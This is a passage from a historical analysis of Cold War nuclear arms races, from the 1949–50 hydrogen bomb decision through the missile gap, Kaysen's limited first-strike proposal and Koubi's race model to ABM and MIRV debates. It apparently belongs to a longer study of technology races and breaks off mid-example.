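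The members disagreed about what kind of promise to make. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex calling for an unconditional commitment never to produce the Super, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide". They thought it uncertain that the Soviets would have one within a decade, and did not think an American programme would deter them from trying. If the Soviets used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote a minority annex that condemned the weapon even more strongly but proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a violator's test without inspectors.

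The five commissioners split three to two against the Super. Their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), estimated that development would take at least three years and that the Soviets would need about as long. The commissioners believed that they would detect the first Soviet test. They also thought that by 1956 building the Super might let the United States destroy little more area than spending the same effort on fission bombs would. One of the three opponents, the physicist Henry Smyth, pointed out that a decision to wait was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. But all five agreed that the United States had to act vigorously and immediately to be reasonably sure of having the bomb as soon as a determined Soviet Union did.

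### The case for starting at once

Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners in favour, made the most direct argument about time. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949), he guessed that development might take about two years, so a Soviet programme begun some years earlier "may be well along to completion". If so, the United States had little or no warning time left. He also warned that if Washington renounced the weapon and later changed its mind in a delicate situation, Moscow might take the reversal as a statement of hostile intent.

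The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "would be intolerable" and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They wanted to establish first whether a thermonuclear explosion was feasible. The physicist Edward Teller had been promoting the hydrogen bomb since the war. He wrote to Fermi in 1945 that if such a bomb was possible, scientists could only delay it by some years (Galison and Bernstein, 1989, *In Any Light*). Most of the other leading scientists changed their positions, some more than once. Fermi reluctantly concluded in 1949 that the United States would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did, so he and Teller differed mainly over whether to try for an agreement first.

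Truman decided on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting with three senior advisers. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the meeting in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice". In Bundy's account, he did not ask how quickly the United States could respond if the Soviets succeeded first. Truman's public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) said only that he had directed the commission "to continue its work". He secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

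### A ban on thermonuclear tests

The idea of a joint pledge returned in 1952, a few months before the first American test. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, suggested on 6 May that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. Neither side would need to inspect the other's territory, because aircraft could collect the fallout from any large test, as they had in 1949. Bush offered this as an illustration, not a firm proposal. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that it would undermine the American position that disclosure and verification had to come first in any disarmament agreement.

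According to Bundy, Bush also pressed his case privately with the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, who would not try to change a plan with so much technical and political momentum. Nobody asked Truman to postpone the test for the sake of a ban. Bundy considered this a missed opportunity. A test ban would have left both sides free to do theoretical research, and it would have worked only if they agreed to it before either had a proven weapon.

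The United States could certainly detect large explosions. On 23 November 1955 Strauss (1955), by then the commission's chairman, wrote to Eisenhower about a Soviet test equivalent to 1 to 5 million tons of TNT, which the CIA's director had reported to the president the day before. A ban would also have needed a line between the Super and the smaller booster, which the scientific advisers wanted to test. The more serious risk was breakout, because a government could do all its research legally and reveal its intentions only by testing, and the other side would then have to catch up. The ban was therefore safe only if the United States could start after a Soviet test and still catch up in time, as it would also have had to do if it had renounced the weapon alone.

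### York's counterfactual

The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined whether the United States could have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and *The Advisors* (1976), starting from what actually happened. *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) supplies some of the details below.

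- **March to May 1951:** Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of any size. In May the United States tested a small fusion reaction in an experiment called George.
- **November 1952:** The United States exploded Mike, its first device using the Teller-Ulam design. It yielded 10 megatons but weighed more than 50 tons. The same month it tested King, a fission bomb of half a megaton.
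- **August 1953:** The Soviet Union tested a device that the Americans called Joe 4. It used some fusion and yielded about 0.4 megatons, but its design could not reach the megaton range.
- **March 1954:** The United States tested Bravo, a 15-megaton device that it could readily adapt for delivery by aircraft.
- **November 1955:** The Soviet Union tested its first multi-megaton hydrogen bomb, which was also deliverable.

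If Joe 4 counts as a hydrogen bomb, the American lead was about nine months, close to Huntington's figure of ten. York did not count it, because the Americans could already produce a larger explosion with fission alone. By his standard the lead was three years.

York then supposed that Truman had followed the scientists' advice and that the Soviets had ignored his restraint. The United States would have kept working on boosters and large fission bombs and tested King by November 1952. The Soviets would still have tested Joe 4 in August 1953. American analysts would have recognised at once that it was partly thermonuclear, and Washington would have launched a crash programme.

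The Mike test came 33 months after Truman's decision. At the same pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have produced an American test in spring 1956. York thought it would probably have gone faster, because by then the Americans would have had better computers, results from booster tests, several more years of theoretical work and broader political support. He estimated that the test would have come between September 1955 and April 1956.

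York's two alternatives differ only in the date of the Soviet test. In the worst plausible case, the Soviets still succeed in November 1955. In the case he thought most probable, they take until 1957 or 1958, because without the Mike explosion they have no proof that a much better design exists and no fallout to analyse.

| Case | First American multi-megaton test | First Soviet multi-megaton test | Gap |
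|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | United States ahead by three years |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | United States ahead by nine months to just over three years |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | Between two months ahead and five months behind |

Under the timing rule, the United States has 27 months of warning from Joe 4 in the worst case, and the counter takes 25 to 32 months, so it is exposed for at most five months. York argued that a few months would not have mattered, because going from a proven prototype to a large number of weapons usually takes several years and the Americans had much greater production capacity. By Wellerstein's figures, the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union had 200.

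### How much depends on the dates

The warning time in York's argument comes entirely from Joe 4, an intermediate step that the American programme had skipped. If the Soviets had skipped it too, the Americans might have had no clear sign of progress until November 1955. A crash programme starting then and taking 25 to 32 months would have succeeded between December 1957 and July 1958, leaving the United States without the weapon for more than two years. The Americans would not have seen Soviet work on paper. But the Soviets could not have relied on an untested design, so they could hardly have built up a dependable arsenal in secret.

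York also had to assume that the Americans would make the crucial discovery on schedule. Wellerstein asks whether Teller and Ulam would have found their design without the crash programme. By York's own account, they found it during the final calculations for George, an experiment the United States had planned in response to the first Soviet atomic test. If the discovery had taken a year longer, the worst-case exposure would have grown from five months to seventeen. The Soviet date is also uncertain, because historians still dispute how Soviet scientists found the design. Some have suggested that they learned from Mike's fallout, but the Soviets later said that they had bungled the analysis. If that is true, York has one less reason to expect a delay, although the Soviets would still have learned from the explosion itself that a better design existed.

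Truman's advisers knew none of these dates. The CIA had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by almost four years, and the advisers could not rule out Strauss's guess that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was nearly finished. Soviet scientists had learned of the idea from several sources, including the spy Klaus Fuchs, who confessed four days before Truman's decision. The administration could not responsibly have counted on 27 months of warning.

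The better argument for waiting was the majority's in October 1949, that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing stockpile. This argument does not depend on a correct forecast of either programme, though it does assume that enough American bombers would survive a surprise attack. Their survival would have been a serious problem only once the Soviets had built hydrogen bombs in some number and could deliver them. Even if York's dates were wrong by a year or two, the United States could probably have waited, because being late would not have been fatal.

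Waiting would still have been politically very difficult. Bundy found York's case "persuasive technically, but not politically", since any president who held back alone would have suffered badly from an apparent Soviet breakthrough. A late start would also have carried the risk Strauss identified, because the crash programme would have begun just when each side was most suspicious of the other.

### Whether Moscow would have held back

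The Soviet evidence offers little support for the majority's hope of leading by example. Bundy found no sign that Stalin or his scientists hesitated, and Soviet accounts describe rapid further work after the test of August 1949. Holloway, who used documents from the Soviet archives, quotes a letter of December 1945 in which Stalin recommended "tenacity and steadfastness" towards the West. In Holloway's interpretation, Stalin avoided compromise because he feared it would make him look weak and invite more pressure. Stalin would probably have accepted a unilateral American renunciation without reciprocating. This does not weaken York's calculation, which already assumes that the Soviets would continue their work.

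A mutual test ban would have required fewer concessions from Stalin than earlier American proposals, because it needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. He might still have refused, but no American official ever proposed it to him. York suggested, more hopefully, that restraint could have delayed the weapon until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, when the two governments might have agreed to limit it, though he thought the chance of this was much less than even.

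Soviet leaders became more openly afraid of nuclear war after Stalin's death. The premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in March 1954 that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization". Khrushchev recalled returning from the 1955 Geneva summit encouraged that his enemies probably feared the Soviets as much as the Soviets feared them. But the hydrogen bomb had caused much of this alarm. Eisenhower was troubled by a report on the Mike test, and Churchill wrote to him that four or five such bombs would obliterate several million people in London. Without the hydrogen bomb tests, the leaders of the mid-1950s might have been less frightened and less interested in an agreement.

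## The missile gap: a race driven by wrong intelligence, 1955–1962

By the end of 1955 both superpowers had tested multi-megaton hydrogen bombs, and the race shifted to ways of delivering them. An intercontinental ballistic missile could reach its target in about half an hour, and neither side could stop one in flight. A state with enough of these missiles might destroy its rival's bombers on the ground. From 1957 to 1961 many American officials and politicians feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have several times as many of these missiles as the United States. But the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the controversy.

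### From the bomber gap to Sputnik

American intelligence overestimated Soviet bombers before it overestimated Soviet missiles. At a Moscow air show on 13 July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new bomber that might be able to reach the United States. Air force intelligence assumed about twice as many existed. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint forecast, said the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers in four or five years.

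The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, describes how this "bomber gap" disappeared. CIA economists studied the tail numbers in photographs of Bisons and found that they all ended in a digit from 0 to 4. They concluded that the factory was building the aircraft in batches of five, not ten as the air force had assumed. The air force resisted this conclusion, partly because a large Soviet bomber fleet justified a large American one.

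The argument ended when the Soviets appeared to have moved on to missiles. They announced a successful intercontinental missile test on 26 August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. In November, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have 500 operational missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Kaplan found no solid evidence behind the figure of 500. Analysts had earlier calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to attack their supposed targets, and air force intelligence reused that number for missiles.

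That autumn the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts advising Eisenhower, warned him that a surprise missile attack could destroy American bombers at their bases. Albert Wohlstetter had already reached the same conclusion in secret work for RAND, and he published it in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. Both thought the danger was losing second-strike capability, which could happen well before the Soviets had 500 missiles. By the estimates of the time, about 100 could destroy almost all the bases of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bomber force.

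Some of the American response made deterrence safer even though the threat was exaggerated. The air force spread its bombers over more bases and began keeping some in the air, and the navy was developing Polaris, a missile it could hide at sea in submarines. But the air force refused to build underground shelters for its bombers. Its officers said the shelters would cost too much, perhaps $10 billion. Kaplan thinks they mainly feared that well-protected bombers would weaken the case for buying more.

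### The estimates and the launchers

From 1959, the forecasters counted missiles on launchers, because a missile without a launcher posed no immediate threat. The table compares three of their estimates with the actual number of Soviet launchers, as American analysts later established it.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 | Air force figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 | 640 |
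| June 1961 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | No figure | 75–125 | 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 38 | 91 | |

The February 1960 forecast of Soviet intercontinental missiles was at least 35 times too high for mid-1961 and four or five times too high for mid-1963. The forecasters had correctly expected a large Soviet programme but were wrong about which missile it would deploy. The first Soviet intercontinental missile, the SS-6, worked well as a rocket but was impractical as a weapon. Its supercooled fuel could not stay in its tanks for long, and each site needed an enormous amount of equipment. American analysts later inferred that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. Until 1961 the continuing tests of the SS-6 looked like preparation for deploying it widely.

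Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of intercontinental missiles, and in June a CIA paper treated his claim as fact.

There were also signs that the forecasts were too high. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet intercontinental test flights. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, pointed out that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so six were far too few for a force of 100 within a year or two. His reasoning was sound, but he concluded that CIA staff were misleading their director about the number of tests. CIA analysts later calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no trace of such an effort. They hesitated to conclude that the forecasts were wrong because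 much of the Soviet Union was still hidden from them.

The forecasts also followed each service's interests. In August 1960 the air force predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the army and navy 200. The army and navy were closest, but they were competing with the air force for money, which gave them a reason to prefer a low number. Few people outside government knew about these disagreements. RAND's analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 missiles, unaware that some agencies expected only 50.

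### What the U-2 and Corona could see

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. It photographed the main missile test ranges in detail, including the one at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan two days after the Soviet announcement of August 1957. The Americans used these photographs, a radar in Turkey and intercepted signals to learn a good deal about the missiles the Soviets were testing, but they learned much less about how many the Soviets had deployed. Analysts expected to find launch sites near railways, and the U-2's 24 flights covered only a small part of the rail network.

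Eisenhower also suspended the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, under pressure from Soviet protests and from officials who hoped for arms control. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Both sites were real, and the one at Yur'ya was for a newer missile, so the photographs might have led analysts to question their assumption about the SS-6 a year earlier than they did. The flights never resumed. They had helped give Eisenhower the confidence to resist demands for a much larger build-up, but he could not explain this to Congress without revealing the aircraft's existence.

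Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, returned its first usable film in August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's but good enough to identify a launch complex, especially once analysts realised that sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges. Analysts could now rule out many suspected sites. They still could not see inside factories or learn Soviet intentions from the photographs, and they sometimes could not tell whether a finished site was ready to fire.

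In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet missile force was practically non-existent. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles.

The official figure fell quickly in September 1961. On 6 September, according to a briefing in the State Department's published records, the agencies' figures for mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" to 125 launchers. On 21 September they agreed on 10 to 25, except for the air force, which put the number at about 50 and considered them a serious threat to American bases. The State Department's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that the analysts had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely deployment areas, so the new figure still rested partly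 on inference, including the judgement that the Soviets were waiting for a better missile.

On 21 October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that American forces could survive a surprise attack and retaliate overwhelmingly. He did not say how few missiles the Soviets had, but he made clear that Washington no longer believed Khrushchev's boasts.

### Kaysen's plan for a limited first strike

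The correction also suggested that the United States might be able to destroy the Soviet intercontinental force before the Soviets could use it. Tension over Berlin made this question urgent. In June 1961 Khrushchev had demanded a German peace treaty by December, including a new status for West Berlin, and the Berlin Wall went up in August. If the Soviets blocked access to the city, the United States planned a series of increasingly large ground operations. If those failed, the president's remaining option was SIOP-62, the plan for general nuclear war.

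That plan assigned 3,423 weapons to 1,077 aiming points in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. It called for striking China even if China had stayed out of the war. Planners expected the full attack to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives the estimated toll as 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles.

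On 5 September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, proposed that the military study a smaller attack than the existing war plan called for. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), he asked whether the destruction the plan would cause was an appropriate response to the defeat of three divisions on the German border. His alternative was a surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. This was not exactly pre-emption or preventive war, because its purpose was to reverse a defeat on the ground.

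Kaysen assumed that the Soviet force depended on 46 home bases for bombers, 26 forward bases where the bombers would stop on the way to America, and at most eight missile sites with two aiming points each. That made 88 aiming points. Attacks on the forward bases could wait an hour, which left 62 for the first wave. Kaysen thought this wave would need 41 bombers, 21 of them hitting two nearby targets each and 20 hitting one each. He would send 55 to allow for breakdowns and low-flying accidents, but he made no allowance for losses to air defences. The bombers would have to fly in under Soviet radar at many different points and drop all their bombs within fifteen minutes.

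Kaysen estimated that this first raid would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its weapons and tell Khrushchev that it would spare Soviet cities if he spared American ones. If the Soviets attacked cities anyway, even a few megatons could kill 5 to 13 million Americans, because so many people lived in New York and Chicago. Kaysen acknowledged that the outcome was very uncertain but saw "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success".

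The attack would have had to work almost perfectly. Under SIOP-62, which often sent several weapons to the same target, the average chance that at least one would explode on it was 87 per cent. If Kaysen's raid had done equally well, about 11 of the 88 aiming points would have escaped, including two of the 16 at missile sites. He assumed each Soviet missile carried a seven-megaton warhead, so a single surviving missile could have killed millions.

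Timing was another problem. Kaysen's fifteen-minute raid would have worked best against Soviet forces on routine standby, but he intended it for use after fighting had begun in Germany, when they would probably be on alert. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) cites a military report that Soviet crews on full alert could launch a fuelled missile in five to ten minutes, while crews on routine standby might need three hours.

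Europe would have remained exposed as well. Kaysen proposed striking the missiles aimed at it in later attacks, or using threats to deter the Soviets from firing them. He seems to have counted 25 aiming points for these missiles. Two weeks later the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had about 75 medium-range missile sites in the western Soviet Union alone, and 250 to 300 working launchers in all.

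The memorandum also warned that, under the existing plan, American bombers launched on a false alarm and then recalled would need about eight hours before they could take off again. Kaysen feared that commanders would therefore be reluctant to accept that an alarm was false.

Kennedy received a summary and sent the military a list of questions, including whether a limited first strike was feasible. On 20 September he met General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command. Power doubted that the Soviets had only about twenty launch pads and wanted to resume U-2 flights. He also advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable. According to Burr, Kennedy did not comment on this advice but asked how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. In October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Lyman Lemnitzer, defended SIOP-62 and tacitly rejected Kaysen's alternative, so Kennedy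 never had a limited plan to use.

Some American military and intelligence leaders apparently expected a better opportunity for a first strike in late 1963, when they thought missile superiority might make one possible, according to The American Prospect (1994), which published a record of a July 1961 briefing to Kennedy on such a strike. By October 1963, however, the Soviets had 105 to 120 working intercontinental launchers, according to a later estimate in the State Department's records, and about twenty were in hardened silos. The number of American missiles was also growing, but the Soviet targets had become more numerous and harder to destroy.

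The Soviet force of 1961 was far too small and exposed to guarantee retaliation. It still deterred Kennedy, who would have had to risk several American cities and many more in Europe on an unrehearsed raid. In the missile model described earlier, *R*, the number of surviving weapons needed to do unacceptable damage, would be very low in this case.

### Missiles in Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent medium-range nuclear missiles to Cuba. One explanation is that Khrushchev was desperate to correct a weakness the Americans had exposed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* recounts that Kennedy's officials began to boast of American superiority and hint that they might use nuclear weapons first. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, emphasises this superiority and the Jupiter missiles the United States had stationed within range of the Soviet Union.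 He argues that Moscow had good reason to fear a first strike, because the Kennedy administration had "strongly considered" one in 1961. The documents better support Burr's description that officials "briefly considered" it, though Soviet leaders could not have known how seriously Washington took the idea.

Lead times make the explanation more plausible. The successor to the SS-6 would not be available in large numbers until late 1962 at the earliest. The Soviets already had many medium-range missiles, and could bring the United States within range in a few months by moving some to Cuba. In mid-1962, 38 launchers could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and the 40 planned for Cuba would have roughly doubled that number.

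But the Soviet leadership had always known that it was behind. In autumn 1961 it learned that Washington knew too and would say so publicly. This made Khrushchev's bluff useless, but he would have had reason to correct the imbalance even if Gilpatric had said nothing.

The main rival explanation is that Khrushchev wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. The United States had backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. In an estimate of 19 September 1962, reprinted by Alpha History, American intelligence analysts judged that the main purpose of the Soviet build-up in Cuba was to defend Castro. But they thought the Soviets were unlikely to install ballistic missiles there, so they were not explaining Khrushchev's decision to do so.

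Khrushchev gave both reasons, the defence of Cuba and the missile balance, in his memoirs, and the settlement of the crisis fits both. He withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that the Jupiters would leave Turkey. The defence of Cuba explains why he chose the island, but Soviet troops and conventional weapons might have been enough to protect it. The missile balance better explains why he sent weapons that could reach American cities. There is much less evidence that the public exposure of Soviet weakness, rather than the weakness itself, affected his decision.

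### Koubi's model of a technology race

American alarm after Sputnik suggests that states work hardest on a new weapon when they think they are behind. Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (*International Organization*, 1999) examines this idea with a formal model in which two states race through three stages to develop the same weapon. Greater effort improves a state's chance of reaching the next stage but does not guarantee it. Each state knows how far the other has got and sets its effort accordingly. The benchmark results, in the model's units, are as follows.

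| Position in the race | Effort by each state | Combined effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tied at the start | 0.34 and 0.34 | 0.68 |
| One state ahead | Leader 0.48, laggard 0.62 | 1.10 |
| Tied near the finish | 0.57 and 0.57 | 1.14 |

Both states make a modest effort at the start, when the weapon is a long way off. Once one moves ahead, both work harder, and the laggard makes nearly 30 per cent more effort than the leader. The laggard has more to fear from another failure because its rival may soon be the only one with the weapon. If the laggard catches up, the leader loses its lead and raises its effort from 0.48 to 0.57.

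Imitation weakens the incentive to get ahead. A side that is behind and can copy its rival's discoveries makes some progress without doing the research itself, and the leader gains less from a discovery it cannot keep to itself.

When the winner can attack the loser, the order of effort reverses and the leader works harder than the laggard. A successful attack could stop the loser from ever catching up, which makes finishing first much more valuable, and the leader is more likely to finish first. In *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, Koubi (1998) used an earlier model in which the leader outspent the laggard. In both models, the leader works harder when its rival catches up.

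Koubi tested the 1999 model against American spending on missiles. The reaction to Sputnik fits the model well, because the United States believed it was behind and started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. But the model assumes that each state knows its true position. The United States was probably ahead by 1959, so the model would predict less effort from it, as the leader. The test works only if the analyst uses the position Washington believed it was in, not its true one.

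The Soviets knew that they were behind, and many Americans believed that the United States was. If each side had made the laggard's effort of 0.62, their combined effort would have been 1.24, more than in any of the benchmark positions. This is only an illustration, since each state would also adjust to what it expected the other to do, but it suggests how a false belief can make a race more intense than accurate information would. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) addresses this limitation with a model in which capabilities can be public, known only to their owner or unknown to everyone.

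In September 1961 the Americans suddenly learned that they were ahead, which should provide a sharper test. Their effort should then have fallen, on Koubi's benchmark, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a new type that crews could keep ready to fire in underground silos. The model deals with the effort to develop a weapon, and much of the later money went on producing missiles that engineers had already designed, so the deployment does not refute it. For the same reason, total missile spending is only a limited test of the model.

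Another explanation for the spending is the air force's own interests. On 18 September, three days before the new estimate, its chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, was still pressing for larger nuclear forces. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, he called them a matter of the highest priority and expected the public and Congress to support a bigger budget. The air force, which had wanted more missiles when it thought the Soviets were ahead, still wanted them after the evidence suggested the Soviets were behind.

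## Missile defence and multiple warheads, 1963–1975

By the mid-1960s the United States had most of its missiles in underground silos and submarines, and the Soviet Union was doing the same. Two new technologies threatened to make these forces less secure. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down warheads in flight. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads that travel on one missile and then separate to hit different targets. Each took about five years or more to bring into service, so a government that waited to see what its rival deployed would be late to respond.

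### How the two technologies worked

An ABM system needs radars to find the incoming warheads, computers to predict their paths and interceptors to destroy them. The interceptors of the 1960s carried nuclear warheads. Those of Nike-Zeus, the first American design, were so slow that they had to take off before the attacking warheads re-entered the atmosphere, where air resistance would have separated the real ones from light decoys. The system's radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few objects at once. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written late in 1966, pointed out that if the United States had built Nike-Zeus in 1959, for $13 to $14 billion, it would have had to tear most of it out almost before it worked.

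The next design, Nike-X, had fixed radars with electronically steered beams and two kinds of interceptor. Spartan was meant to destroy warheads above the atmosphere, at ranges of more than 400 nautical miles. Sprint could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so it could be launched after the decoys had fallen behind the warheads. But a nuclear explosion at high altitude, including one of the defender's own, could blind the radars. Nor could anyone rehearse a defence against a large attack.

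The last stage of a MIRVed missile keeps manoeuvring after the main engines stop and releases its warheads one at a time on different paths. An attacker can use these warheads to overwhelm a defence or to hit several targets with one missile. Accuracy matters more as the warheads get smaller. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the American programme, cites figures that the defence official Paul Nitze gave Congress in 1967. By his figures, ten 50-kiloton warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields as a single 10-megaton warhead, but only 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos.

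### Moscow, Tallinn and the American hedge

In 1964 the Soviet Union displayed a large interceptor that NATO called Galosh. By late 1966 it was building six Galosh complexes around Moscow, with 16 launchers each, and McNamara expected all 96 launchers to be ready by 1970–71. American analysts agreed that the system was a missile defence and that a heavy attack would overwhelm it.

Analysts disagreed about a second system, which they named after the Estonian capital, Tallinn. It ran across the north-western approaches to the Soviet Union and had at least 22 complexes, most with 18 launchers. Its layout and radars suggested a defence against fast, high-flying bombers. But American B-52s could fly low, where such a defence would be useless, so some analysts concluded that it must be a cheap missile defence. They knew very little about the interceptor. The official estimate was that Tallinn could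 defend large areas against missiles only if separate long-range radars supplied it with tracking data, and that many of the complexes were badly placed to receive that data.

The argument reached the president. According to the record of a January 1967 meeting, *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967*, General Gruenther stressed that not all the intelligence agencies accepted that Tallinn was purely an anti-aircraft system. A State Department history recounts that just over a year earlier, the White House adviser Spurgeon Keeny had seen no realistic threat in the Soviet systems but added that "this isn't to say you shouldn't still be scared".

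McNamara planned as if the Soviets would have some kind of missile defence around their major cities by the early 1970s. As a hedge, he sped up Poseidon, a new submarine missile, and ordered Minuteman III, a silo-based missile with three MIRVs. The timing rule explains why he did not wait. The Pentagon had decided to develop MIRVs for both forces in autumn 1964, and the first Minuteman IIIs entered service in 1970, almost six years later. To answer a Soviet defence expected in 1972, the United States had to start by about 1966. It took until about 1968 or 1969 for almost all analysts to accept that Tallinn was not a missile defence, according to the former official Morton Halperin and the arms-control advocate Jeremy Stone. If the United States had started only then, and Tallinn had been a missile defence, the country would have been exposed for two or three years.

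The United States went straight from developing MIRVs to deploying them. It could have hedged more cheaply by doing the engineering and delaying deployment. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, an American plan for strategic forces in fiscal years 1967 to 1971, took this approach with penetration aids, the decoys and other devices used to confuse a defence. It proposed about $115 million of research in the first year so that the United States could deploy them, if needed, "within intelligence lead times" on the Soviet system.

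Soviet missile defences turned out to be much smaller than the threat the United States had hedged against. In a comment printed with Wohlstetter's *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974), Nitze recalled an earlier forecast of some 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviets had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. Nitze thought the American programme was part of the reason. The Soviets had tested an earlier system, Griffon, against both aircraft and missiles, and in his view they gave up on using it against missiles because it would not work against MIRVs and decoys. He may have been right, but he cited no Soviet evidence.

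### McNamara's action and reaction

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy Nike-X around American cities. McNamara told Johnson that this would be futile because the Soviets would respond by adding missiles. He estimated how many Americans would die in a Soviet first strike in 1976, with and without such a response.

| American defence | Investment cost | Deaths if the Soviets do not respond | Deaths if they add mobile missiles |
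|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 million | Not applicable |
| Nationwide cover, with extra protection for 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million, after adding 200 missiles |
| Nationwide cover, with heavier protection for 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million, after adding 650 missiles |

He expected the true costs to be 50 to 100 per cent higher. The Soviets could cancel out the defence for between a quarter and one and two-thirds times the American cost, depending on how many American deaths they thought they needed to threaten. They would also judge the defence by how well it would work if the United States struck first and it had to deal only with what was left of the Soviet force. In that case the heavier defence would cut American deaths from 80 million to 5 million. This created a severe security dilemma, because a defence meant to limit the damage if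 deterrence failed could look to Moscow like preparation for an attack.

McNamara made the argument public in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He warned of a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" in which a heavy American defence would strongly motivate the Soviets to build enough missiles to defeat it (extract in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). He also spoke of the "mad momentum" of new weapons (quoted in Time's *The Missing Card*). He then announced that the United States would build a "thin" $5 billion ABM system against China, which did not yet have a missile that could reach America.

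Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, treated the speech as the most puzzling event in the affair and looked to bureaucratic and domestic politics for an explanation. Without a request from the administration, Congress had already voted about $168 million to prepare for production. McNamara had warned Johnson that most Americans would at first favour deployment simply because the Soviets were deploying. A thin system gave its supporters something without committing the country to a defence against the Soviet Union. But Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, noted that it would also protect Minuteman to a significant degree against Soviet attack. Soviet planners also had no guarantee that the system would stay thin.

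Soviet leaders did not yet accept McNamara's reasoning. When he and Johnson presented it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin replied that defences save lives and that the two countries should limit offensive weapons first.

### Why MIRVs favour the side that fires first

Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and that each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. Firing all 1,000 destroys about 700 silos, which leaves the attacker with no missiles and the defender with 300. Firing 500 destroys about 350, which leaves the attacker with 500 and the defender with 650.

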